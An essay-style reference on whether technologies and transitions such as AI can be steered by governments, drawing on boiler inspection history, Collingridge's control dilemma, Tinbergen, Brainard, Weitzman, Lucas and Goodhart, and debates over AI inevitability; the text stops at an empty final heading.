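# Whether major technological transitions can be governed by conventional steering tools

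## What it means to steer a technology or to pass through a transition

Technology governance means deciding which technologies a society uses and under what conditions. Governments mostly do this one product at a time, by defining the product, identifying who is responsible for it and setting a rule. People have long disagreed about whether this method can also manage a change as large as industrialisation, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the disagreement. Steam power is a useful first example because it can be studied both as a set of products to regulate and as part of industrialisation.

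An examiner can certify a steam boiler. Under Britain's Factories Act 1961, as set out in *Part II Safety (General Provisions)* (1992), each certificate applied to one identified boiler. If the examiner's report set conditions for safe working, the factory had to run the boiler within them. If the examination led to a lower maximum pressure, the examiner had 28 days to send the district inspector a copy of the report. Nobody could have written such a certificate for industrialisation, because it had no owner or maker, went on for generations, and changed the towns, courts and parliaments that had to respond to it.

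Economists call a technology with this kind of reach a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea in the 1990s, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. They said that such a technology is used as an input in many sectors, keeps improving, and makes research in those sectors more productive as it improves. A better engine, for example, leads people to invent things the engine-maker never thought of. They gave the steam engine and the electric motor as likely past cases, and computers as a contemporary one. These technologies are hard to regulate because they lead other people to invent things, so much of their effect on society comes from downstream businesses that a rule about the original technology does not reach.

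### The product view

This reference coins the terms "product view" for the inspector's way of looking and "passage view" for the alternative.

The product view treats a technology as an identifiable object with a responsible producer, and assumes a government can manage it by setting targets and using levers. A target is a measurable outcome that a policy aims for, such as an emissions level. A lever is something a government can set directly to influence that outcome, such as a tax or a standard. The view makes four assumptions, three of which held almost perfectly for boilers.

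Steering a technology requires an identifiable object, someone answerable for it, and a measurable target. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882*, in the Irish Statute Book, defined a boiler in one sentence, roughly as a closed vessel for making steam or heating liquids. It made the owner or user answerable by requiring them to notify the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, within twenty-four hours of an explosion or face a fine. The official form had to include the numbers of people killed and injured, which a government could try to reduce.

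The remaining assumption is that the lever has a known effect, and even with boilers the effect of inspection was uncertain. According to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, a private inspection body called the Manchester Steam Users' Association recorded 44 explosions in its 1896 count, only one of them in a member's boiler. Inspection may not explain the difference. The historian Peter Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, reports a suggestion made to Parliament in 1870 that the firms which paid for inspection were the careful ones, whose equipment was in good order anyway. The count also doesn't give an accident rate unless we know how many boilers the members owned.

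Regulators who use certificates and fines assume that there is an object to certify and a responsible person to fine. Anton Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that AI strains both assumptions, because agents act with less and less direction from any one person and some social harms come from many products together.

### The passage view and its three claims

The passage view treats a large transition as a period a society goes through, whose end state nobody can specify in advance. A government that accepts this has no final target to aim for. It can more usefully ask how much harm people suffer during the transition, how soon they notice mistakes, and what they manage to keep. The idea also appears outside AI. *Control in Crisis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes planners in climate and infrastructure policy who start from ignorance they do not expect to overcome, and contrasts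 their humility with the twentieth-century expert's search for control.

People who speak of passing through a transition often treat three claims as one: that the transition will come whatever anyone does, that nobody can know its end state, and that it changes the people and institutions that would steer it. Each can be true while the other two are false, and each would make different steering tools ineffective.

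A small country that imported all its television sets could not have prevented the move from analogue to digital broadcasting. It did know what the result would be, and the change left its ministries and voters much as they were. A ban would have been pointless, but the country could still choose a technical standard, set a switch-off date within limits and help poorer households buy receivers.

Not knowing a technology's end state undermines the steering tools that depend on forecasts, even when the technology can be stopped. Suppose one government owns the only laboratory working on a new material. It can close the laboratory tomorrow, so nothing about the material is inevitable, but its officials may have no idea how people would use it. They cannot set a sensible numerical target for its effects in thirty years, or write a design standard for uses that nobody has thought of. They can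 still ban the material, because stopping it doesn't require a forecast of where it would have led, although justifying the ban may.

Boilers are also an example of a transition that changes the people who would steer it. The explosions were not inevitable, and engineers understood their causes. But when a parliamentary committee considered compulsory inspection in 1870 and 1871, at least eleven of its eventual nineteen members came from manufacturing or trade, and its chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association. The committee opposed compulsion. Bartrip doubts that such a body could be objective, since some of its members were steam users themselves. This kind of change threatens any tool that must stay independent for a long time, such as an inspectorate.

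A transition can produce new regulators as well as compromised ones, so steering does not always get weaker. Bartrip also treats industrialisation as the starting point of almost all nineteenth-century social reform, and the trade unions, a product of industrial work, took up the boiler question in the mid-1870s.

### Five things that steering can act on

Arguments about whether anyone can govern a technology often go wrong because "steering" can refer to several aims. It means deliberate action to change whether a technology arrives, how fast it arrives, what form it takes, the terms on which it is used, or who bears its burdens. The three claims are more relevant to some of these aims than to others.

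| What steering acts on | Typical tools | Claim that threatens them most |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it comes | Ban, moratorium | The transition comes whatever anyone does |
| How fast | Export control, subsidy | The same, if rivals carry on regardless |
| In what form | Design standard, choice of research to fund | Nobody can know the end state |
| On what terms of use | Certificate, licence, duty to report | Nobody can know the end state, where new uses keep appearing |
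| Who bears the costs | Tax, compensation, liability | The transition changes who holds power |

The rows overlap. A heavy tax slows adoption as well as shifting costs, and a strict enough licence amounts to a ban. Still, showing that a ban would fail does not establish whether licences or compensation would work.

### Collingridge's control dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, set out the best-known account of why steering is hard, which does not require any of the three claims to hold at full strength. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review,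 attributes the later difficulty partly to groups that have grown up around the technology and have an interest in its continuance. Collingridge called the condition entrenchment. The related term lock-in covers the investments, habits and rules that make a technology hard to change.

Collingridge wrote "costly and slow", which is short of impossible, and his remedy depends on the difference. If people cannot foresee their mistakes, they should prefer choices with a low control cost, his term for the cost of applying a remedy once a decision has turned out wrong. He also favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and end up not much worse off than if they had chosen correctly. He wanted societies to keep several options open, which is easier with many small units than with a few large ones.

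In a hypothetical example, a country expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity supply. It can build one large power station for $1 billion or twenty small ones for $60 million each, $1.2 billion in total. If the forecast is right, the large station saves $200 million. If demand reaches only half the forecast, the country can stop after ten small stations, having spent $600 million, whereas the large station would still have cost $1 billion. If p is the probability of this shortfall, the expected cost of the small stations is 1,200 − 600p million dollars, which is less than 1,000 million when p is above one third. Planners rarely know p. Where they also do not know the cost of a remedy, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs.

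He also explained why planners build the large station anyway, calling the process the hedging circle. They fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they adopt a high forecast of demand and build to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the forecast comes true. The planners then look vindicated, and smaller or thriftier options seem riskier. This is awkward for the product view, because the new supply helped create the demand that justified it.

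Collingridge identified four warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

Some decisions, however, cannot be taken in small steps. Kling, in *On wicked problems and public policy*, quotes an objection from the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber: "One cannot build a freeway to see how it works". Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge thought societies should avoid such decisions. His position is consistent, but it would rule out many motorways. Collingridge also wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say in correcting it, but Genus and Stirling criticise him for never explaining who counts as affected or how they would prevail against stronger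 interests.

General-purpose technologies raise a further difficulty. Each firm's decision to adopt one may be small and reversible, while together those decisions produce a result that nobody chose or can reverse. The ability to correct each decision easily does not help with the combined result. This fits *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among its hard cases.

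### Two essays on AI from 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opened his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* by describing the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He considers it inevitable because the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. He adds that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on, and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement on them. He concludes that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable.

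Only the premise about the recipe concerns the technology. The rest of the argument is about competition and the lack of enforcement, and it would weaken if rivals found a way to check that they were all keeping to an agreement. Amodei runs a company that builds these systems, so the argument deserves a close reading, but his position is no reason to think it false.

He considers the technology's arrival inevitable, but his proposals aim to influence how fast it develops in some countries, what rules its developers work under, and who pays. He wants export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks could hold back autocracies for a few years. He supports transparency rules for AI developers, and he expects that progressive taxation will be needed, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular.

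In a separate argument about those who would do the steering, Amodei writes that datacentres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the finances of large technology companies. He thinks there is so much money in AI that even simple rules are hard to pass. If he is right, this is a problem for taxes and transparency laws too, and would remain one even if everybody could agree to stop.

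In *Nobody's Blueprint*, Eunji Emily Kim (2026), a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, argues that AI is difficult to govern because its end state is open. She first compares it with the internet. The American government paid for the internet's early development and federal agencies defined its protocols, so the state kept some control over the foundations after private firms arrived in the 1990s. Private laboratories built the foundations of AI themselves, and they learn what their models can do by scaling them up and observing the results. In Kim's account, nuclear power and aerospace were uncertain too, but they had endpoints that institutions could orient themselves around. She considers AI's endpoint undetermined as well as unknown, because it depends on choices that nobody has made yet. This is a problem, in her view, because "governance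 presupposes a subject, something with a direction that can be steered".

If the end of a transition is fixed but unknown, there is nothing left to decide about it. If it is undetermined because it depends on future choices, there is a great deal to decide, and Kim's premise becomes a reason to act early. The premise does undermine steering toward a target, since nobody can aim at an end that does not exist yet.

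Kim's model for acting without a target is the regulation of genetically modified crops. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter the food system and under what conditions, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand. They did not try to match the biotechnology industry's research or settle where it should lead. The example counts against a strong reading of Kim's own premise, because governments steered the terms on which a technology was used while its direction was still open.

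But the example relies on the product view more than she acknowledges. A modified crop is a distinct organism that somebody wants to sell, and an official can refuse permission before it is planted. Kim proposes similar conditions for AI in public services and critical infrastructure, and for automated decisions about jobs, credit and benefits, while granting that the entry points are not obvious. When a public agency buys a system, an official can likewise refuse it before it is switched on. But it is much harder to say when a general-purpose model enters society if millions of people already use it and its developer keeps changing it.

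## The conditions under which targets and levers work

An official who can refuse permission for a modified crop needs to predict very little, because refusal keeps the crop out of the fields. A government that wants a technology to spread at a chosen speed, or its gains to reach particular people, has to predict how firms and households will respond. Economists worked out most of the theory of this problem between about 1950 and the mid-1970s, chiefly for managing inflation and employment. Their results show when a government can reach a target and how hard it should pull a lever. Each result assumes that something stays fixed while the government acts, and the product and passage views differ largely over whether it does.

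### Tinbergen's rule

Economists usually start from tax rates and work out the employment that follows. Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist who became the first director of his country's Central Planning Bureau in 1945, approached policy in reverse, starting from political goals and working out the tax rates needed to meet them. Tinbergen (1951), in *A Comparative Study of Two Decision Models*, credited the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch with drawing attention to these "inverted problems".

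Suppose each lever's effect on each target is proportional to how far the government moves that lever. A government with n targets and m levers then has n equations, with the lever settings as the unknowns. It can reach any combination of target values only if at least n of its levers have independent effects, so m must be at least n. Economists call this Tinbergen's rule, from his 1952 book.

In a hypothetical case, a parliament uses one tax on automated machinery to pursue two targets. It wants 8 per cent of factories to automate each year, down from the 12 per cent that would do so without the tax, and it wants $20 billion a year for workers who lose their jobs. Each percentage point of tax lowers the automation rate by 0.4 percentage points and raises $1 billion a year. A 10 per cent tax would meet the pace target but raise only $10 billion. Raising the full $20 billion would require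 a 20 per cent tax, which would cut the automation rate to 4 per cent, and any tax rate in between would miss both targets.

Parliament can solve the problem with a second lever, such as general income tax. It can then set the machinery tax at 10 per cent to control the pace of automation and raise the other $10 billion from income tax. The second lever must have a different effect from the first. An annual licence fee on the same machines would not count if it slowed automation by the same amount for every dollar it raised. The rule is only a minimum requirement, since the solution may call for a tax higher than any parliament would pass.

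Tinbergen took the aims of policy as given and noted that they may already contradict one another. A large transition makes this more likely because it keeps producing new problems for a government to turn into aims. But Tinbergen's rule does not require anyone to know where the transition ends. A government can set targets for next year's pace of automation and next year's compensation fund even if nobody can say what factories will look like in thirty years.

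### How hard to pull an uncertain lever

In the example, Parliament knows exactly what its tax will do. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, asked what a government should do when it is unsure what effect a policy will have.

Let x be the setting of the lever and T the target. Each unit of x moves the outcome by an uncertain amount with mean a and variance s². The government wants to minimise the expected square of its miss, which is

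(ax − T)² + s²x².

The left-hand term is the average miss, and the right-hand term is the unpredictability that the government itself adds by pulling. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best setting:

x = aT/(a² + s²).

If s is zero, the best pull is T/a, the full strength needed to hit the target. If a = 1 and s = 1, the best pull is T/2, so the government pulls half as hard as it would under certainty and expects to get only halfway. Pulling at full strength then gives an expected squared miss of T², the same as doing nothing, while pulling at half strength gives T²/2. If s is three times as large as a, the best pull is a tenth of full strength.

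Whether a policy-maker should be cautious depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (Batini, Martin and Salmon, 1999), a Bank of England article, contrasts Brainard's case with one where the only uncertainty comes from outside shocks, such as a bad harvest. Those shocks cause misses whatever the policy-maker does, so the best policy ignores them. Caution helps only when moving the lever makes the outcome less predictable. Caution also makes policy more gradual, because a partial response leaves some of the problem for the next period.

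In 1995 the economist Alan Blinder, then a central banker, said policymakers should work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less", according to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a paper from Australia's central bank. Blinder thought this advice extremely wise but admitted that the result behind it is not robust.

The best-known exception is uncertainty about how long a problem will last. Söderström (2002) showed in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* that a central bank may do best to respond more aggressively when it is unsure how persistent inflation is. The bank does so to avoid bad outcomes later, as Söderström explained in the working-paper version. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the result to work by Craine in 1979 and lists later confirmations in more complex models.

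A simpler example than Söderström's shows why. A ministry faces a harm of size 10 and has one chance to act. Setting the lever to x adds x² to the ministry's loss, and any harm left next year adds the square of its size. If the lever removes exactly x and the remaining harm stays the same size, the ministry minimises x² + (10 − x)² and chooses x = 5. Now suppose the remaining harm is equally likely to vanish or to double. Its average size is unchanged, but its average square doubles, because doubling a harm quadruples its square. The ministry should now choose x = 6.7. The table adds Brainard's problem, with a lever whose effect has mean 1 and variance 1.

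| | Lever's effect known | Lever's effect uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining harm stays the same | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Remaining harm vanishes or doubles | 6.7 | 4.0 |

A ministry in the middle of a transition is usually in the bottom right-hand cell. It doesn't know what its lever does, which is a reason to pull gently, or whether an early harm will fade or become entrenched, which is a reason to pull hard. With these numbers, doubt about the lever has the larger effect, but with other numbers it might not. An argument for going slowly because of uncertainty therefore needs to specify what is uncertain.

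Brainard's formula also assumes that the government knows a and s, and that overshooting is as bad as undershooting. In practice, policy-makers may not even know which variables belong in their model. Batini and colleagues describe how Thomas Sargent looked for the rule with the least bad worst case and found that it could be more aggressive than the ordinary rule. They conclude that general lessons are hard to draw.

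### Prices against limits

A government that has chosen its target still has to choose the type of lever. It can set a price, such as a pollution tax, and let firms decide how much to produce, or it can set the quantity and let firms bear whatever that costs. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) points out that the two are equivalent when the government knows everything, because every quantity has a price that would bring it about. Both require the same information, so one can have an advantage over the other only when there is uncertainty.

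He derived a formula for the case where the government has to fix its instruction before it knows the firms' costs. Let q be the amount of something desirable, such as pollution removed. B″ is the slope of its marginal benefit, which is negative because each further tonne removed does less good. C″ is the slope of its marginal cost, and s² is now the variance of the shock to marginal cost. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

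s²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

The formula's sign depends only on whether marginal benefit or marginal cost changes faster. If marginal benefit does, the sign is negative and the government should set a quantity.

Suppose a ministry plans for firms to remove 50 tonnes of a pollutant. It expects the next tonne to cost $100 to remove and to prevent $100 of damage. Each further tonne costs $1 more to remove than the last, so C″ = 1. Costs may turn out $10 a tonne higher or lower than expected, with equal probability, so s² = 100.

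Suppose also that damage rises steeply, with each tonne left in the air doing $4 more harm than the one before, so B″ = −4. If costs turn out high, the best amount to remove is 48 tonnes, only slightly below the plan, because letting the pollution build up is so harmful. Firms facing a $100 tax would stop at 40 tonnes, which would leave society $160 worse off than the best outcome. Firms under a limit that requires them to remove 50 tonnes would remove slightly too much, at a loss of $10. The limit is better by $150, as the formula predicts, and the losses are the same if costs turn out low.

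If damage rises gently, say B″ = −0.25, the best response to high costs is to remove only 42 tonnes. The tax, which still gives 40, now loses $2.50, while the order to remove 50 loses $40, so the tax is better by $37.50. A tax lets the quantity change with costs and a limit fixes it, so the choice depends on how much harm a wrong quantity would do. Weitzman gives the extreme example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplanes. Setting a price for flights would be the efficient way to get them, but the rescuers would not know how many planes were coming, and too few would mean disaster.

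Uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula, provided it is independent of uncertainty about costs. A regulator can therefore be badly wrong about how harmful a technology is and still choose the right type of lever, as long as it knows whether the harm rises steeply or gently. For AI, expecting a sudden jump in danger beyond some level of capability is an argument for a limit, while concern about the gradual loss of office jobs is a better argument for a tax.

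The choice also depends on what an inspector can measure. Weitzman's example is open-pit mining. A price per unit of pollution is of little use there because nobody can easily record how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. He added that an executive agency setting prices might be more flexible than a legislature setting quantities, but also more likely to give in to special interests.

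The result applies to some extent when countries act separately. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when several jurisdictions affect one another and their uncertainties are independent, each should still choose between a price and a quantity by comparing the slopes of its own marginal costs and marginal benefits. This finding concerns the type of instrument, and does not mean that separate countries will set it as strictly as they would together.

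The comparison between prices and quantities matters only because governments are slow. If planners could adjust their instructions continually and firms responded at once, Weitzman writes, planners could choose between the two on other grounds. In practice they are "at least temporarily locking themselves into certain consequences", which is a milder version of Collingridge's worry that control becomes slow and costly. A year between revisions is likely to cause larger losses when a technology's costs change quickly.

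### When people respond to the lever

All three results take people's behaviour as given, or at least as drawn from a stable range. Robert Lucas, an American economist, challenged this assumption in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time estimated statistical relations from past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that those relations summarise decisions people made while expecting the old policies. When policies change, people make different decisions, and the relations change too.

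His best-known criticism was of the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment equals 5 per cent minus half of any unexpected inflation. For years people expect inflation of 2 per cent, and whenever it reaches 4 per cent, unemployment falls to 4 per cent. A statistician would correctly report that each extra point of inflation has gone with half a point less unemployment. But if a government then holds inflation at 4 per cent to keep unemployment down, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent while inflation stays at 4 per cent.

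This differs from Brainard's problem, in which the range of the lever's possible effects does not depend on what the government does, and the government can allow for that range by using the lever less. In the inflation example, the lever has no long-run effect, and caution about the old estimate would not reveal that. Batini and colleagues, Bank of England economists who calculated interest-rate rules from past British data, also warn that the best rule for their estimated coefficients may change those coefficients once somebody adopts it.

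Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical relations that had looked reliable in the 1960s broke down when the British authorities began to use them to control the money supply. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to almost any indicator. A ministry that renews factory licences according to how few accidents a firm reports will receive fewer reports, whether or not fewer accidents happen. A rule that covers AI models above a certain amount of training computation can fail similarly if developers find other ways to make a model capable.

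Lucas's argument is mainly about changes in what people expect a policy to do, and Goodhart's is about the gap between a measure and the thing it stands for. A lever can have either problem without the other. In the inflation example, the policy fails even though the inflation figure stays accurate, and a firm can hide its accidents without changing its expectations.

The passage view's claim that a transition changes its steerers has the same structure as Lucas's argument but goes further. Lucas places the government outside the economy, so only the people it governs respond. On the passage view, the government responds too. In Brainard's terms, the transition changes the average effect a and the spread s, and it may also change the target T, because new industries come to fund campaigns and supply experts. The manufacturers on the parliamentary committee on boilers were a small example.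 Lucas doesn't prove that governments respond this way, and whether one does in a given case is a question for historians and political scientists. But his argument does give a reason not to treat a policy's measured success under old conditions as evidence about new ones.

Lucas's critique is fatal only where nobody can predict how people will respond to a lever, which is more likely in a new industry than in an old one with decades of data. If a government can predict the response, it can include it in the calculation. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* sets out a way to simulate a policy in an existing model while letting people's expectations change with it, and applies it to two models of the American economy. But Moos (2016), in *The Transvaluation of the Theory of Economic Policy*, considers the possibility that Lucas undermined economists' belief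 that they could intervene usefully at all, bringing "implicit policy nihilism" into macroeconomics.

### Luhmann against Scharpf

Two 1989 papers in the *Politische Vierteljahresschrift*, a German political science journal, debated a more radical objection. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that politics cannot steer other parts of society at all. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf replied that it sometimes can, because it steers organisations.

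Luhmann saw modern society as a set of systems, among them the economy, law, science and politics, each of which handles events only in its own terms. The economy deals in payments, the law in what is legal or illegal, and politics in who holds power. He defined steering as reducing the difference between how something is and how it should be, and thought a system could steer only itself. When a parliament taxes a chemical to protect rivers, the tax enters the economy only as a change in costs. Firms may pay it, move production or raise their prices, depending on what is profitable.

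Scharpf accepted that different areas of society follow different logics, but he pointed out that decisions are taken by organisations such as firms, trade unions, ministries and trade associations, which can handle several logics at once. A chemical company's managers, for example, have to make money, obey the law and listen to their scientists at the same time. A minister can bargain with them, threaten them with legislation or help them to organise. Scharpf argued that whether this works depends on who the parties are and on the institutions in which they deal with each other, so it has to be investigated case by case.

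In a 1987 book, Scharpf compared how Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany had coped with the economic crises of the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. Governments could use their budgets and interest rates to fight one, but this tended to make the other worse. This is Tinbergen's problem of too few levers, and Scharpf argued that trade unions held the missing one because they could restrain wages. Austria's centralised unions delivered this restraint, but in Britain the unions' agreement with the Labour government collapsed in the winter of 1978–79.

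Luhmann's argument does not show that steering is impossible. Weitzman's pollution tax works because firms treat it as a cost and respond in their own terms. The government does not need firms to care about pollution, as long as their response is regular enough to predict. To rule out steering, Luhmann would need to show that other systems respond irregularly, a problem that Lucas and Goodhart identified and that varies from case to case.

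Scharpf's reply applies only where a government has somebody to bargain with. The Austrian government could bargain with a union federation that spoke for most organised workers. A general-purpose technology has a few large producers, who are easy to find, but its millions of users have no common representative. The transition may also change which levers a government has, by breaking up the organisations it used to act through or creating new ones.

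### Adoption speed as a lever

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) uses a model to apply the older theory of targets and levers to the AI transition, which is still under way. Chen, an engineer at New York University, asks whether fast adoption of AI could cause a slump even if the technology works well, and presents the paper as a stress test rather than a forecast.

The mechanism is a feedback loop. When firms replace staff with AI to save money, total wages fall. Demand for goods then falls too, because workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do (85 per cent against 15 per cent in the model). Firms with weaker sales automate more to cut costs further. New kinds of work counter this by creating jobs. If AI's capability grows slowly enough, the share of income going to workers settles at a lower level or does not fall at all. If capability grows faster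 than a threshold rate, the loop sustains itself and the workers' share falls towards zero unless the government acts.

Chen proposes two main kinds of lever, one for pace and one for distribution. Governments could slow adoption by requiring safety tests before deployment, licensing large training runs, or phasing AI into sensitive sectors such as finance. They could also transfer money to households. In the simulations with rapid AI progress, workers start with 56 per cent of national income. Large transfers after a delay of six months keep their share above 40 per cent, but with small transfers after more than two years, it falls by more than 40 per cent. Chen also suggests taxing AI computation and giving the revenue to displaced workers. Used alone, this tax would be like the machinery tax, because a single rate would have to control both pace and distribution.

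The pace of automation probably matters because policies take time to respond. Chen estimates that interest rates can respond to a crisis within about six months, while new transfer programmes take one to three years, and retraining and similar reforms take three to ten. At the model's adoption speed, firms go from 10 to 90 per cent of the eventual level of automation in about 2.2 years. Halving that speed would extend this to 4.4 years, long enough for a parliament to pass a transfer programme and for payments to begin.

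Chen also wants governments to keep growth in capability below the threshold, but the model supports this proposal less well. With Chen's own values, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.46 a year. The scenario Chen labels extreme has growth of 0.40, which is below that threshold, yet the paper presents it as an example of the explosive case. Under the same formula, halving the share of suitable tasks that firms automate raises the threshold only from about 0.46 to 0.47, so adoption barely affects it. A regulator could not use this threshold as a target. In a separate exercise with 2,000 random combinations of assumptions, the typical result was harmless, and about 14 per cent led to a severe shortfall in demand.

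There is little evidence that the loop has started. Across 22 groups of American occupations, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the groups more exposed to AI. But wages in those groups had also grown more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before the current AI tools existed, and the additional slowdown is too small to distinguish from chance.

Chen allows that a measure can fail without anyone cheating. If AI produces more while wages fall, national output can keep rising as workers' incomes shrink, and a government watching output would act too late. The model gives less information about how much any particular rule would slow adoption, and Brainard's calculation depends on that number. The model also uses a fixed adoption curve, although firms would see the rule coming. A company has reason to deploy in December if it expects licensing to begin in January, and to move its work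 abroad if it expects its foreign rivals to escape the rule.

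## The dispute over whether competition decides the path of technology

A government that slows only its own firms may fall behind countries that do not slow theirs. Some writers draw the much broader conclusion that competition decides which technologies people develop, and that governments can at most change when those technologies arrive. If they are right, taxes, limits and licences do little more than delay them.

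### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning one technology or pursuing another, but the water still reaches the valley floor. The three argue that inventors discover technologies in a roughly fixed order because each invention depends on earlier ones, and that economic incentives reward whoever takes the next step. They conclude that machines will eventually do virtually every human job, because AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that only helps them. In their view, people can therefore choose only whether to hasten the change or wait for others to make it.

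The three men have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Their company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies train their models, and its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. In their April 2025 launch notice, *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, they put the world's annual wages at around $60 trillion and presented that sum as their potential market. Their essay on inevitability ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. They also know the field, since Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI's progress, and the other two worked there as researchers, according to Fortune.

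In *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the essay, Luke Drago argues that people who thought an outcome certain would not need to recruit anyone to bring it about. He too has a commercial interest, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users. But he overlooks that Barnett and colleagues think effort changes the date. They want full automation early because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth. If effort changes the date, though, the speed of the transition is open to choice even on their account.

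### What the historical evidence supports

Much of the essay's evidence concerns inventors who reached the same result separately. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

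These cases are good evidence that no single inventor was necessary, so a government that closes one laboratory should expect another to make the same invention. They are weaker evidence that the inventions were inevitable. Hall and Héroult both worked in industrial economies that had electricity and buyers for cheap metal, so they shared economic conditions as well as the laws of physics. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out those that were possible but that nobody made.

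Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later. Drago answers that people brought the technology forward by choice. Google published the research behind today's language models when secrecy would have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. His evidence is that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020, but cheaper computing could also explain that change.

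The essay also compares societies that had no contact. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, the number zero and professional armies. Drago counters that Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one over sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow.

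Mexico had no carts until the Spanish conquest brought them. Their absence before then is evidence against the claim that every society develops roughly the same technologies in the same order, but it does not show that a society can go without a useful technology once its rivals have it.

Barnett and colleagues also list attempts at restraint that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments held back nuclear power, but say this was possible because coal, gas and hydroelectricity could do the same work. In their view, attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else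 can provide. Drago points out that this is a much narrower claim than the one about the stream. It is more plausible, but it needs an explanation of how an advantage for some people becomes a necessity for everyone.

### Dafoe's mechanism

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind, developed such an account as an academic and explained it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Critics of determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, a new technology at first gives every group an option it is free to ignore. Then one group uses it and becomes richer or stronger in war. Its rivals find it harder to keep their markets or territory, and they either adopt the technology or lose resources to that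 group. Eventually most surviving groups use it, including some that would have preferred a world without it.

He uses the mechanism to explain why scholars disagree. Those who study a workshop or a design meeting see people arguing about what to build and conclude that choice matters, while those who study several centuries see steady trends that nobody planned. Both can be right, because competition limits small decisions without dictating each one. Competition also works through anticipation. An aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel rather than waiting for a crash, and a government may reform its army because it expects a war, even if the war never happens.

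A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the advantage. Let p be the share of a population, of firms for example, that has adopted a technology. The odds of adoption are p/(1 − p). Suppose these odds grow by a fraction s in every period because adopters do better than the rest. At 1 per cent adoption the odds are 1 to 99, and at 50 per cent they are even, so they have to grow 99-fold. The number of periods this takes is

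t = ln 99 / ln(1 + s).

| Growth in the odds per period | Periods to go from 1 per cent to half |
|---|---|
| 1% | 462 |
| 5% | 94 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 11 |

If a period is one year, a society has almost a century to respond before half the population adopts a technology with a 5 per cent advantage, and about eleven years if the advantage is 50 per cent. Starting earlier also helps regulators less when the advantage is larger. Responding when 0.1 per cent of the population has adopted the technology, instead of 1 per cent, would add 47 years in the slower case and only six in the faster one.

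The formula holds s fixed, but a government can change it. A tax that cut the growth in the odds from 50 to 20 per cent a year would delay the spread by fourteen years, and a tax that removed the whole advantage would stop it. Such a tax works within a country because every firm pays it. No authority can levy one on rival states, and a state that taxes only its own firms does not reduce its rivals' gains. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore hardest to escape in competition between states.

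### Japan and Perry's ships

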